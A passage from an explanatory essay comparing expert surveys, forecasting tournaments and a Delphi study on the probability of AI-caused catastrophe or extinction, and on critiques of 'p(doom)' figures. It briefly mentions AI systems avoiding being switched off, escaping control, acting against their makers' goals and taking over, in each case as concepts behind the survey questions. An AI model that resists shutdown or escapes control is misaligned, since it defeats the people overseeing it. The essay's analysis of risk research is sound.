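| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
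| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The latest survey can support a claim that researchers expect machines to outdo people at everything in 18 years or in 74, depending on whether someone quotes only the first column of results or only the second. Government policy would look very different in the two cases.

AI Impacts has no firm explanation for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Grace and colleagues write of the 2023 results, "We do not know what accounts for this gap". Portfolio reports that in the latest survey the researchers still found it unclear why the gap was so large, though they thought that differences in the definitions and questions might contribute. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to date the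 automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the jobs that are hardest to automate may well have led respondents to name a later date.

Some respondents may also have misread the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the definition includes an instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption. If policy analysts can make this mistake with the paper to consult, so can researchers answering a questionnaire, and the mistake would make the forecast FAOL date later.

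The form of the answer also affects the forecast. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50 per cent chance of being feasible, and their combined forecast was 17 years. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and their combined forecast was 34 years. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the overall forecast between 2022 and 2023. The shift is still informative because AI Impacts used both forms in both surveys, so the effect of the form should largely cancel out.

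In an essay on its methods, AI Impacts proposes pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers and quoting a range instead of a single year. For the 2023 survey, this gives a 20 per cent chance that all tasks or occupations could be automated by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. A range is harder to quote than a single year, but it shows the disagreement and prevents writers from choosing between the two questions.

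The extinction questions look steadier, with medians of 5 or 10 per cent in every version, but every version asks for a percentage. In a study by Karger and colleagues, some college graduates saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of other participants. Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers might react similarly, though perhaps less strongly because of their mathematical training. In the FAQ, Grace adds that someone who means 0.0001 per cent, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally write 0 or 1, not 5. That answers the suspicion that people rounded up tiny numbers, but it doesn't show what the same researchers would have answered if they had first seen the odds of being killed by lightning.

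### Who was not invited

AI Impacts can only reach people who publish at its six venues. Frontier AI companies have published less and less there in recent years, so their staff are probably under-represented, according to Portfolio. Invited people in industry were also less likely to reply than invited academics. Other expert surveys have the same gap. Of the 227 participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and nine at a frontier AI company.

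It's hard to say which way the shortage of company staff skews the results. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI systems could speed up AI research to the point of explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews are far too few to show whether that pattern is general, but if it is, including more company staff would bring the expected date of HLMI forward. It might not raise the estimated probability of extinction, because someone can expect rapid progress and also trust their employer to control it.

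The invitation list also leaves out most people who study the effects of AI on society. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts should include FAccT and AIES, two conferences on fairness and ethics in AI. Adding them would bring in more ethicists and social scientists, many of whom think discrimination, surveillance and working conditions deserve more attention than extinction. Their absence matters little if the question is what people who build AI systems think about the technology. It becomes a bigger problem when a newspaper describes researchers who published at six technical venues simply as "experts", because sociologists who study how institutions handle dangerous technology have knowledge about catastrophe that specialists in image recognition lack.

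Mitchell ignored her invitation to the survey, as she generally does with requests for work from strangers. She suspects that it attracts people with less email to answer, who tend to be junior. AI Impacts' data support her suspicion that respondents skew junior, but senior and junior respondents gave similar answers about extremely bad outcomes, so the imbalance probably had little effect on those answers.

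### Groups that worry more

Some groups give far higher estimates than AI Impacts' respondents. In February 2026, before a small summit on existential risk, the organisers asked leading figures in that field to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, and nine people gave 70 per cent or more.

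Almost everyone there had already decided that the danger was worth devoting a career to. The question also did not mention AI, so the answers include the risks from nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad in itself. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. The 25 per cent median is therefore good evidence of how worried this group is, but poor evidence of how worried a neutral expert would become after studying the subject.

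The Harvard audience of March 2026 gave a still higher mean estimate, about 50 per cent, before the event began. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He also co-wrote the paper reporting the results, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. It covers the 89 of roughly 180 attendees who completed surveys both before and after his talk. Only eight were faculty members or academic researchers.

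Answers to another of its questions show how strongly such an audience selects itself. Before the talk, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed with the same statement. Some of the difference may come from two years of AI progress, but much of it must come from who chooses to attend a talk on this subject.

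After the event the mean rose to 56.9 per cent. Nine of the 15 people who had known little about the arguments beforehand raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Newcomers' estimates can evidently change a lot in an hour, so there is reason to be careful with any survey in which most respondents have hardly thought about the question. People may also have felt some pressure to give the speaker's answer, although the poll was anonymous.

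*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is a survey of 111 AI experts that focuses on their familiarity with the arguments about existential risk. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 per cent replied. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, and he added about 100 doctoral students, some 20 professional contacts and the fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent, about ten people, were safety researchers.

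Field asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. In his table, 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. (He writes in his abstract that just 21 per cent had heard of it, which cannot be right if 37 per cent knew at least a little about it.) The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with these ideas.

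Field suggests that more experts would take the risk seriously if the basic concepts were better explained. That may be true, but concern could also come before knowledge, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The ten safety researchers also account for part of the link between knowledge and concern. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.6 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship in Cambridge, where people learn the vocabulary and are worried for other reasons too. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that they are the ones who need educating.

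Of his respondents, 77 per cent thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent thought such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent because a person can think that a danger deserves attention and also that others exaggerate it.

### The charge of exaggeration

After the 2023 results made headlines about a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, several researchers told Scientific American that AI Impacts' questions were slanted towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that they came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not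 every researcher accepts.

He is right about the assumption, but it appears only in the question about the long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the mean answer to that question was lower than the mean answer to the general extinction question.

Dietterich's refusal is a better argument than his objection, because it shows that at least one sceptic is missing from the sample because of his views. Grace says she knows of a few such cases, and she cites a tiny informal poll which suggested that they could make up about a tenth of non-respondents. If that were true in 2023, all of them would have answered below 10 per cent, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who answered, the share of invited researchers giving at least 10 per cent would fall from about 47 to 43 per cent. On those assumptions, principled refusals change the estimate little, and the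 larger uncertainty is how the thousands who never opened the email would have answered.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. But the version of the question that named loss of control as the cause produced the highest median, so more specific questions might have made the results look more alarming.

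Grace concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that it isn't clear how much of the stated probability refers to literal extinction and how much to lasting disempowerment or other disasters. Several respondents wrote in other outcomes, and AI researchers often seem more worried about these, which is some evidence that extinction accounts for only a small part. A headline saying that researchers see a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstates what the survey found.

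Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts gets money from funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replied that such funding is easy to find, so she has little incentive to please anyone. AI Impacts publishes its questions in full, along with the anonymised answers, so readers can check them.

Dietterich also objects that few respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before giving a number, and that AI Impacts doesn't ask them to justify it. He would rather see money go to careful study of each risk and benefit. Grace largely agrees that the answers are guesses. She calls them rough estimates, better treated as a reason for dedicated analysis than as figures to act on. But she argues that they are still useful, because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The survey disproves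 that claim, even if the 760 researchers who gave at least 10 per cent were the only worried people on the list.

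## Forecasting panels, tournaments and Delphi studies

Some studies of expert opinion avoid the problem Dietterich complains of, that people can answer a survey without analysing the risk or defending their number. The researchers pick participants individually, ask them for written reasons, show them each other's reasons, and let them revise their answers. They may question the same people month after month. If a question will eventually have a known answer, such as how much money Americans report losing to cybercrime in 2031, they can also score each forecast for accuracy.

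Forecasting panels, tournaments and Delphi studies take far more of participants' time than a questionnaire does, so the groups are small, and those who agree to join are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. But researchers learn why participants hold their views and whether good counter-arguments change their minds.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Williams, who co-wrote one of the institute's accounts of the results, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

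Participants forecast alone at first, then in teams, and later in teams that mixed experts with superforecasters. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had reason to persuade and to listen. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to lead everyone to much the same estimates, but the two groups still disagreed at the end. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 per cent.

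Nothing could happen in four months that would prove either group wrong about 2100. The two groups also tend to reason differently. Superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions about the near future, where it is usually right to assume that things will go on much as before. That assumption makes human extinction seem unlikely, because it has never happened. Specialists are more inclined to start from a mechanism, such as an AI system that escapes control, and ask what would stop it. An argument that seems strong from one starting point may seem weak from the other. Selection probably widened the gap too, because specialists who spend months on a tournament about existential risk are likely to take the subject seriously already.

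The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all domain experts, gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for events before 2030 that might change their minds, but neither group moved far towards the other. The 20 per cent figure is weak evidence of what experts in general think, since the institute chose these people because they disagreed.

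By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate on them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, so these scores give neither group a reason to defer to the other.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the institute has surveyed a standing panel roughly every month on subjects ranging from mathematics to employment, and it plans to continue until 2028. In its first months the panel had 339 experts, of whom 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in industry and 68 were economists. Twenty of the experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

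Experts' professions made little difference to their forecasts of AI progress. In the first three rounds, the institute compared professions, including economists and people who build AI, and found significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, not many more than chance would produce. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attributed about half the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between individual experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

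The ninth round, in May and June 2026, dealt with major risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of that period, or over 800 million people. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause such a catastrophe, assuming first slow and then rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

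| AI-caused catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If AI progress is rapid, the panel's risk estimates rise fivefold for 2050 and 2100, and about twelvefold for 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this is because governments and society would have less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, so their low estimates depend partly on regulation arriving in time.

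Panellists also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert gave 15 per cent by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30 per cent. Some who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in so much else that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. On that view, a nuclear war could count as an AI catastrophe if AI had helped to start it, so part of the disagreement is about how to assign causes.

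The answers were very different when the institute asked about a smaller disaster, an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62 per cent chance, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about this kind of disaster, although those in the 2022 tournament had been far less worried about extinction. They seem to expect AI to do serious harm but doubt that the harm will lead to extinction.

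The panel's experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 50 per cent that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would block or limit a new AI model's launch over safety concerns by 2030. The experts' median was 25 per cent for 2028 and 75 per cent for 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count this because Anthropic had already released the models.

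These forecasts make it hard to treat the panel's catastrophe figures as estimates of the risk of unregulated AI. The slow and rapid scenarios describe what AI can do but don't specify government policy. An expert who sees about a 50 per cent chance that a major government will hold back a model by 2030 is probably assuming some regulation when she gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100.

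### The correction of 2025

Combining the table's two columns into a single risk estimate requires knowing how likely each scenario is. The panel's first report, in November 2025, appeared to give these probabilities. The institute wrote that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance to rapid progress by 2030 and a 28 per cent chance to slow progress, which left about half for a scenario in between.

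The institute had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality, rather than how likely each scenario was. No official statistic will show whether progress was "rapid", so a vote among the panellists gives the institute something to score the forecasts against. But experts can expect the same share of the vote while disagreeing about how likely a scenario is. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, answers 20 per cent for the rapid scenario. Another expert thinks there is a one-in-five chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. He may also answer 20 per cent, because that is the share he expects on average.

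Readers on an online forum pointed out the mistake, and the institute soon changed the text. It now states that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The corrected figure may still be close to what the experts believe, especially if many of them ignored the difference, but this can't be confirmed from their answers. Weighting the 2 and 10 per cent in the table by 28 and 23 per cent would therefore repeat the mistake. If the risk in the middle scenario lies between the other two, the experts' median answers point to an overall risk by 2100 of between 2 and 10 per cent.

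### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to giving an estimate for unregulated AI. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland carried out this Delphi study between September and November 2025 and published it in June 2026. Its 272 participants came from 37 countries. Each had worked on AI risk or in a similar field for at least two years, or had made at least three substantial contributions to research on the subject. They were specialists in AI risk, whereas most of AI Impacts' respondents build AI.

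The researchers invited 826 people by email or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 (20 per cent) responded. The other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks, so there is no response rate for them. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it did not influence the analysis.

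The study covers 24 risks, from a classification that condenses 1,725 risks in earlier lists. They include discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud, misinformation, overreliance on AI, environmental harm, unemployment, and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 experts rated the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 rated environmental harm.

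For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Harm counted as catastrophic if it passed a threshold in any of ten areas. The thresholds included more than one million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial loss, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, and "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The experts did this for two scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, organisations and governments continue what they already do and take no further measures specifically against AI risks. In the scenario with pragmatic mitigations, they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

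Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds, and some changed their minds. One raised their estimates for the race between AI developers after other participants' comments showed how many severe disasters could begin with companies cutting corners. Overall, the experts still disagreed sharply at the end about the probability of catastrophe.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a mean probability of catastrophe above 10 per cent by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, five were still above 10 per cent, and none of the 24 fell below 5 per cent. The table shows some of the leading risks and all five that stayed above 10 per cent.

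| Risk | Experts in the area | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | over 10% | 11% |
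| Environmental harm | 34 | over 10% | 12% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons or hacking, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or an AI system with the wrong goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only the deliberate use of AI to attack others. "Misalignment" means that an AI system acts against the goals of the people who made or use it. "Competitive dynamics" are the pressures on competing developers to release systems before they are safe.

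Eighteen risks of more than 10 per cent each do not make a catastrophe almost certain, because the risks overlap heavily. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus and killed two million people, that one event could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons and perhaps governance failure. With eighteen independent risks of exactly 10 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. The researchers didn't ask for the overall probability, and it can't be worked out from the separate figures.

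The form may also have raised the lowest figures. People given five boxes to fill tend to put something in each, and a cautious expert might give 5 per cent to the most extreme box for almost any risk. This would help explain why experts gave even minor-sounding risks, such as exposure to toxic content, at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe after mitigation.

### Whom the experts hold responsible

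Participants rated seven groups on their vulnerability to each risk and their responsibility for addressing it. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. On a scale from 1 to 5, both groups had median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for most risks. Members of the public who are affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3 for responsibility but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Participants rated providers of computing power and data as the least vulnerable.

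Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that competition gives laboratories and governments little incentive to slow down or spend enough on safety, and that laws and treaties may therefore become necessary. In his view, a company that delays a product to make it safer bears the cost, while others get most of the benefit. This is a standard economic argument for regulation. The ratings support its premise that those who could reduce the risk would not suffer most from it, but they don't show which rules would work, because the study didn't cover that question.

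A minority disagreed about where responsibility lies. One expert compared AI to a knife and argued that the user becomes responsible at some point, because a manufacturer who had to prevent every crime would end up selling blunt knives. Another thought that employers who replace workers with AI should answer for lost jobs, not the developers, arguing that nobody blames the makers of solar panels for unemployment among coal miners. If so, rules that bind frontier AI companies would be the wrong tool for dealing with unemployment. The study's definition of "responsible" also combined who ought to act, who is able to act and who causes the harm, so two experts could give a government the same rating for different reasons.

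### What the monetary threshold does

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the study's main result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions". But in this study, a loss of $100 billion is enough for harm to count as catastrophic, even if nobody dies.

The monetary threshold is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly economic output. It is also far lower than the value usually placed on a million deaths, the loss of life at the same level of the scale. American government departments typically value one prevented death at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so a million deaths are equivalent to over $10 trillion, a hundred times the monetary threshold.

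The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial with six experts because some of the harms already cost more than that each year. Even the higher threshold is easy to reach if losses accumulate over five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. At that rate, reported US losses alone would pass $100 billion within five years, although only some of them would be due to AI. The institute's median expert expects the yearly figure to reach $46 billion by 2031 if AI progress is slow, and $70 billion if it is rapid.

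Comments from participants in the Delphi study show that calculations about the threshold for catastrophic harm influenced their ratings. One wrote that cyberattacks already do more economic damage each year than the catastrophic level requires, and another wrote the same about financial scams. Both took the threshold to be $20 billion a year, apparently after spreading $100 billion over five years, and so considered catastrophic harm to be already happening and likely to continue.

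The effect on unemployment is just as large. One participant calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would be $100 billion, enough to count as catastrophic, and pointed out that this could happen while society as a whole flourished. A million people are well under 1 per cent of the American labour force. The 11 per cent chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment, even with mitigations, is therefore not an estimate of mass unemployment.

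The institute's panel used the same sum in its question about a smaller disaster, which helps show how much depends on the threshold.

| Harm caused by AI | Deadline | Assumption | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies | 2030 | Slow AI progress | 0.08% (median) |
| More than 10% of humanity dies | 2030 | Rapid AI progress | 1% (median) |
| One event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2031 | None | about 16% (from medians) |
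| Dangerous capabilities cause more than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or an equivalent harm | 2030 | Business as usual | 21.5% (mean) |

The 16 per cent is a rough calculation. The median expert on the panel gave the event a 62 per cent chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031, which multiply to about 16 per cent. The Delphi figure is higher although its threshold for deaths is 20,000 times as high, which suggests that financial losses and intangible harms, such as damage to democracy, account for much of the figure. The Delphi participants could also count losses that build up gradually, while the panel had to imagine a single event. The Delphi figure is also likely to be higher because it is a mean, which a few very worried experts can raise, and because the participants specialised in AI risk.

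The chance of a million deaths must be lower than 21.5 per cent, but the study can't show by how much, because participants gave one probability for all ten areas of harm together. Its ranking of the risks is more reliable than the percentages, but has the same weakness, because some harms are easier to price than others.

### How close this comes to the risk of unregulated AI

The business-as-usual scenario tells experts what to assume about policy, which is an advantage over every extinction question in the AI Impacts surveys. It assumes that existing practices continue and nothing is added to them. When the participants answered in autumn 2025, makers of general-purpose models already had legal duties in the EU, and companies had made voluntary promises. An expert who thinks the existing rules do some good would presumably give a higher risk estimate for a world with no rules.

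Governments and companies have also done more since then, so the scenario is already partly out of date. New York has a law on frontier models, and in September 2026 six companies promised outside audits. If these measures have any effect, the real world is now somewhere between the study's two scenarios.

The scenario with pragmatic mitigations doesn't describe binding regulation either, since companies could bring it about without any new law. The researchers kept the description short on purpose because they feared that details such as a level of spending would steer the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies, and the comments show that they did. One participant took mitigation to include mandatory tests before a model's release and limits on computing power. Another objected to the words "cost-effective" because safety in nuclear power doesn't depend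 on what is cheap. An expert who expects only modest efforts would predict little improvement, even if she believed that strict laws would work very well.

A reader of *New paper*, the team's online summary of the study, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk, not only AI. He suggested that if they barely changed, AI might have become part of existing dangers without making the world more dangerous. A participant had similarly asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only harm that would not have happened without it. The study's instructions don't specify which to count. Regulating AI can prevent only the second kind, so the figures may overstate how much harm regulation could prevent.

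The difference between the two scenarios is more useful for that decision than either figure alone, because some of these problems affect both estimates equally. Mitigation lowers the estimated risk from dangerous capabilities by a little under half and the risk from competitive dynamics by more than half. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from such comparisons, since a higher initial risk has more room to fall. Still, the estimated risk from competitive dynamics started lower than the risk from power centralisation and fell further, from 16.6 to 7 per cent compared with 18 to 11 per cent. This would make sense if participants thought that companies and governments could agree to slow a race but would find it much harder to make the winners share their power.

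## Whether probabilities of catastrophe carry information

An expert's probability estimate helps a government only if it is connected to the real chance of the event. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his former doctoral student Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI have no such connection. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a researcher's resignation in September 2026 introduced millions of people to "p(doom)", the insiders' term for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor then reposted their essay with a new introduction, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026).

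### The argument

Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways a forecaster can convince a sceptic. One is to count similar past events. Car insurers, for example, count accidents among similar drivers, who form a "reference class". Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20 per cent. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

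Another way is to reason from a tested theory. Astronomers can work out how often large asteroids hit Earth from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, and they can use physics to work out how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI progress and government.

That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster can back up with a record of success, but nobody has such a record on extinction. The two authors conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these forecasts and should ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' numbers. Their reason is partly political. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for example, owes the people who lose by it a better explanation than a guess.

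They don't reject forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and in the new introduction he calls its work extremely valuable.

Part of the danger can be studied, so the point about theory is a little too sweeping. Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, examined whether nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate could kill everyone. They found that extinction "cannot be ruled out" but that anyone attempting it would face significant constraints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Work like this can show which routes to extinction are hard, but not how a system much cleverer than its makers would behave. Vermeer says extinction forecasts are "better understood as prophecies".

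### What the number can mean

Suppose someone puts the probability of extinction from AI this century at 10 per cent. A standard interpretation is that she is as confident of it as of drawing a red ball from an urn with ten red balls and ninety white ones. She can make that comparison without a record of earlier extinctions. Her estimates also have to be consistent, so her probability of extinction by 2050 can't be higher than her probability of extinction by 2100, though consistent estimates can still be badly wrong.

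The two authors accept that people can give probabilities to unique events. They object only that there is too little evidence about AI catastrophe to make the probabilities reliable enough for policy. Doom Debates' podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) misses this argument when it accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how evidence should change degrees of belief.

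A reader who commented on the essay raised a problem that matters more for unregulated AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that people do nothing about it, but AI poses no risk unless people build it. Forecasters seem to imagine AI becoming more capable without becoming safer, but companies work on controllability anyway because customers want products that follow instructions. Forecasters can still compare two policies that someone has described, as the Delphi participants did, so the reader went too far in concluding that the whole approach was useless.

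### Whether skill carries over

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill in one field is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction. Few people, they point out, would believe a brilliant election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year. They also argue that a forecaster's score would hardly reveal a habit of overestimating very small risks. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second never goes below 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million event. They forecast separate sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95 per cent chance of getting the better score. With the Brier score, the average squared error,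 it would take about a trillion.

They call this kind of overestimation "simply empirically undetectable", but their example makes it unusually hard to detect. The two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and because they forecast separate events, luck outweighs the difference. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough with the logarithmic score. A test of only rare events would need far fewer. If a forecaster gives 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events and is right, about three should happen, and there is only a 5 per cent chance that none will. If the probability of each event is really one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, which would be fair evidence that the forecaster's figures are too high. Finding 300 suitable events would take work, and the test would still not include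 extinction.

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters of different sizes. Philip Tetlock, whose research gave rise to the term "superforecaster", is part of the project. The smallest disasters cost a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and the largest kills a tenth of humanity. Forecasts of the smaller losses can be compared with what happens. The AI systems' estimates for the largest disaster are below 0.5 per cent by 2030 and below 5 per cent by 2050. Astronomers reason about asteroids in a similar way, but small and large asteroids obey the same physics, whereas an AI-assisted fraud that costs a billion pounds may have very little in common with an AI takeover.

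Forecasters' record on AI progress is mixed, and they have often underestimated it. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. It happened in July 2025. AI Impacts' respondents seem to have been surprised as well, since they brought their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Superforecasters did only about as well as experts on the tournament's resolved questions overall, so there is little support for the essay's advice that anyone who insists on using extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones.

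People who underestimated AI progress have not necessarily underestimated the danger, and predicting progress correctly does not make someone reliable about extinction, because capability is only one part of the forecast. Two forecasters could agree on every question about capabilities, including a 90 per cent chance that machines will surpass people this century. One might think there is then a one-in-five chance of losing control of the machines, and a one-in-two chance that nobody contains the damage, which makes the risk 9 per cent. The other might put these chances at one in fifty and one in ten, which makes it 0.18 per cent. Their scores on capabilities would be identical, although their estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of 50.

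Narayanan and Kapoor found the same gap in a forecast they agreed with. More than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a combined 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined this as performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but exam performance doesn't even show whether AI will replace workers. Harford retells the case of a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect, but the company's planners hadn't thought seriously about whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

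### What disagreement shows

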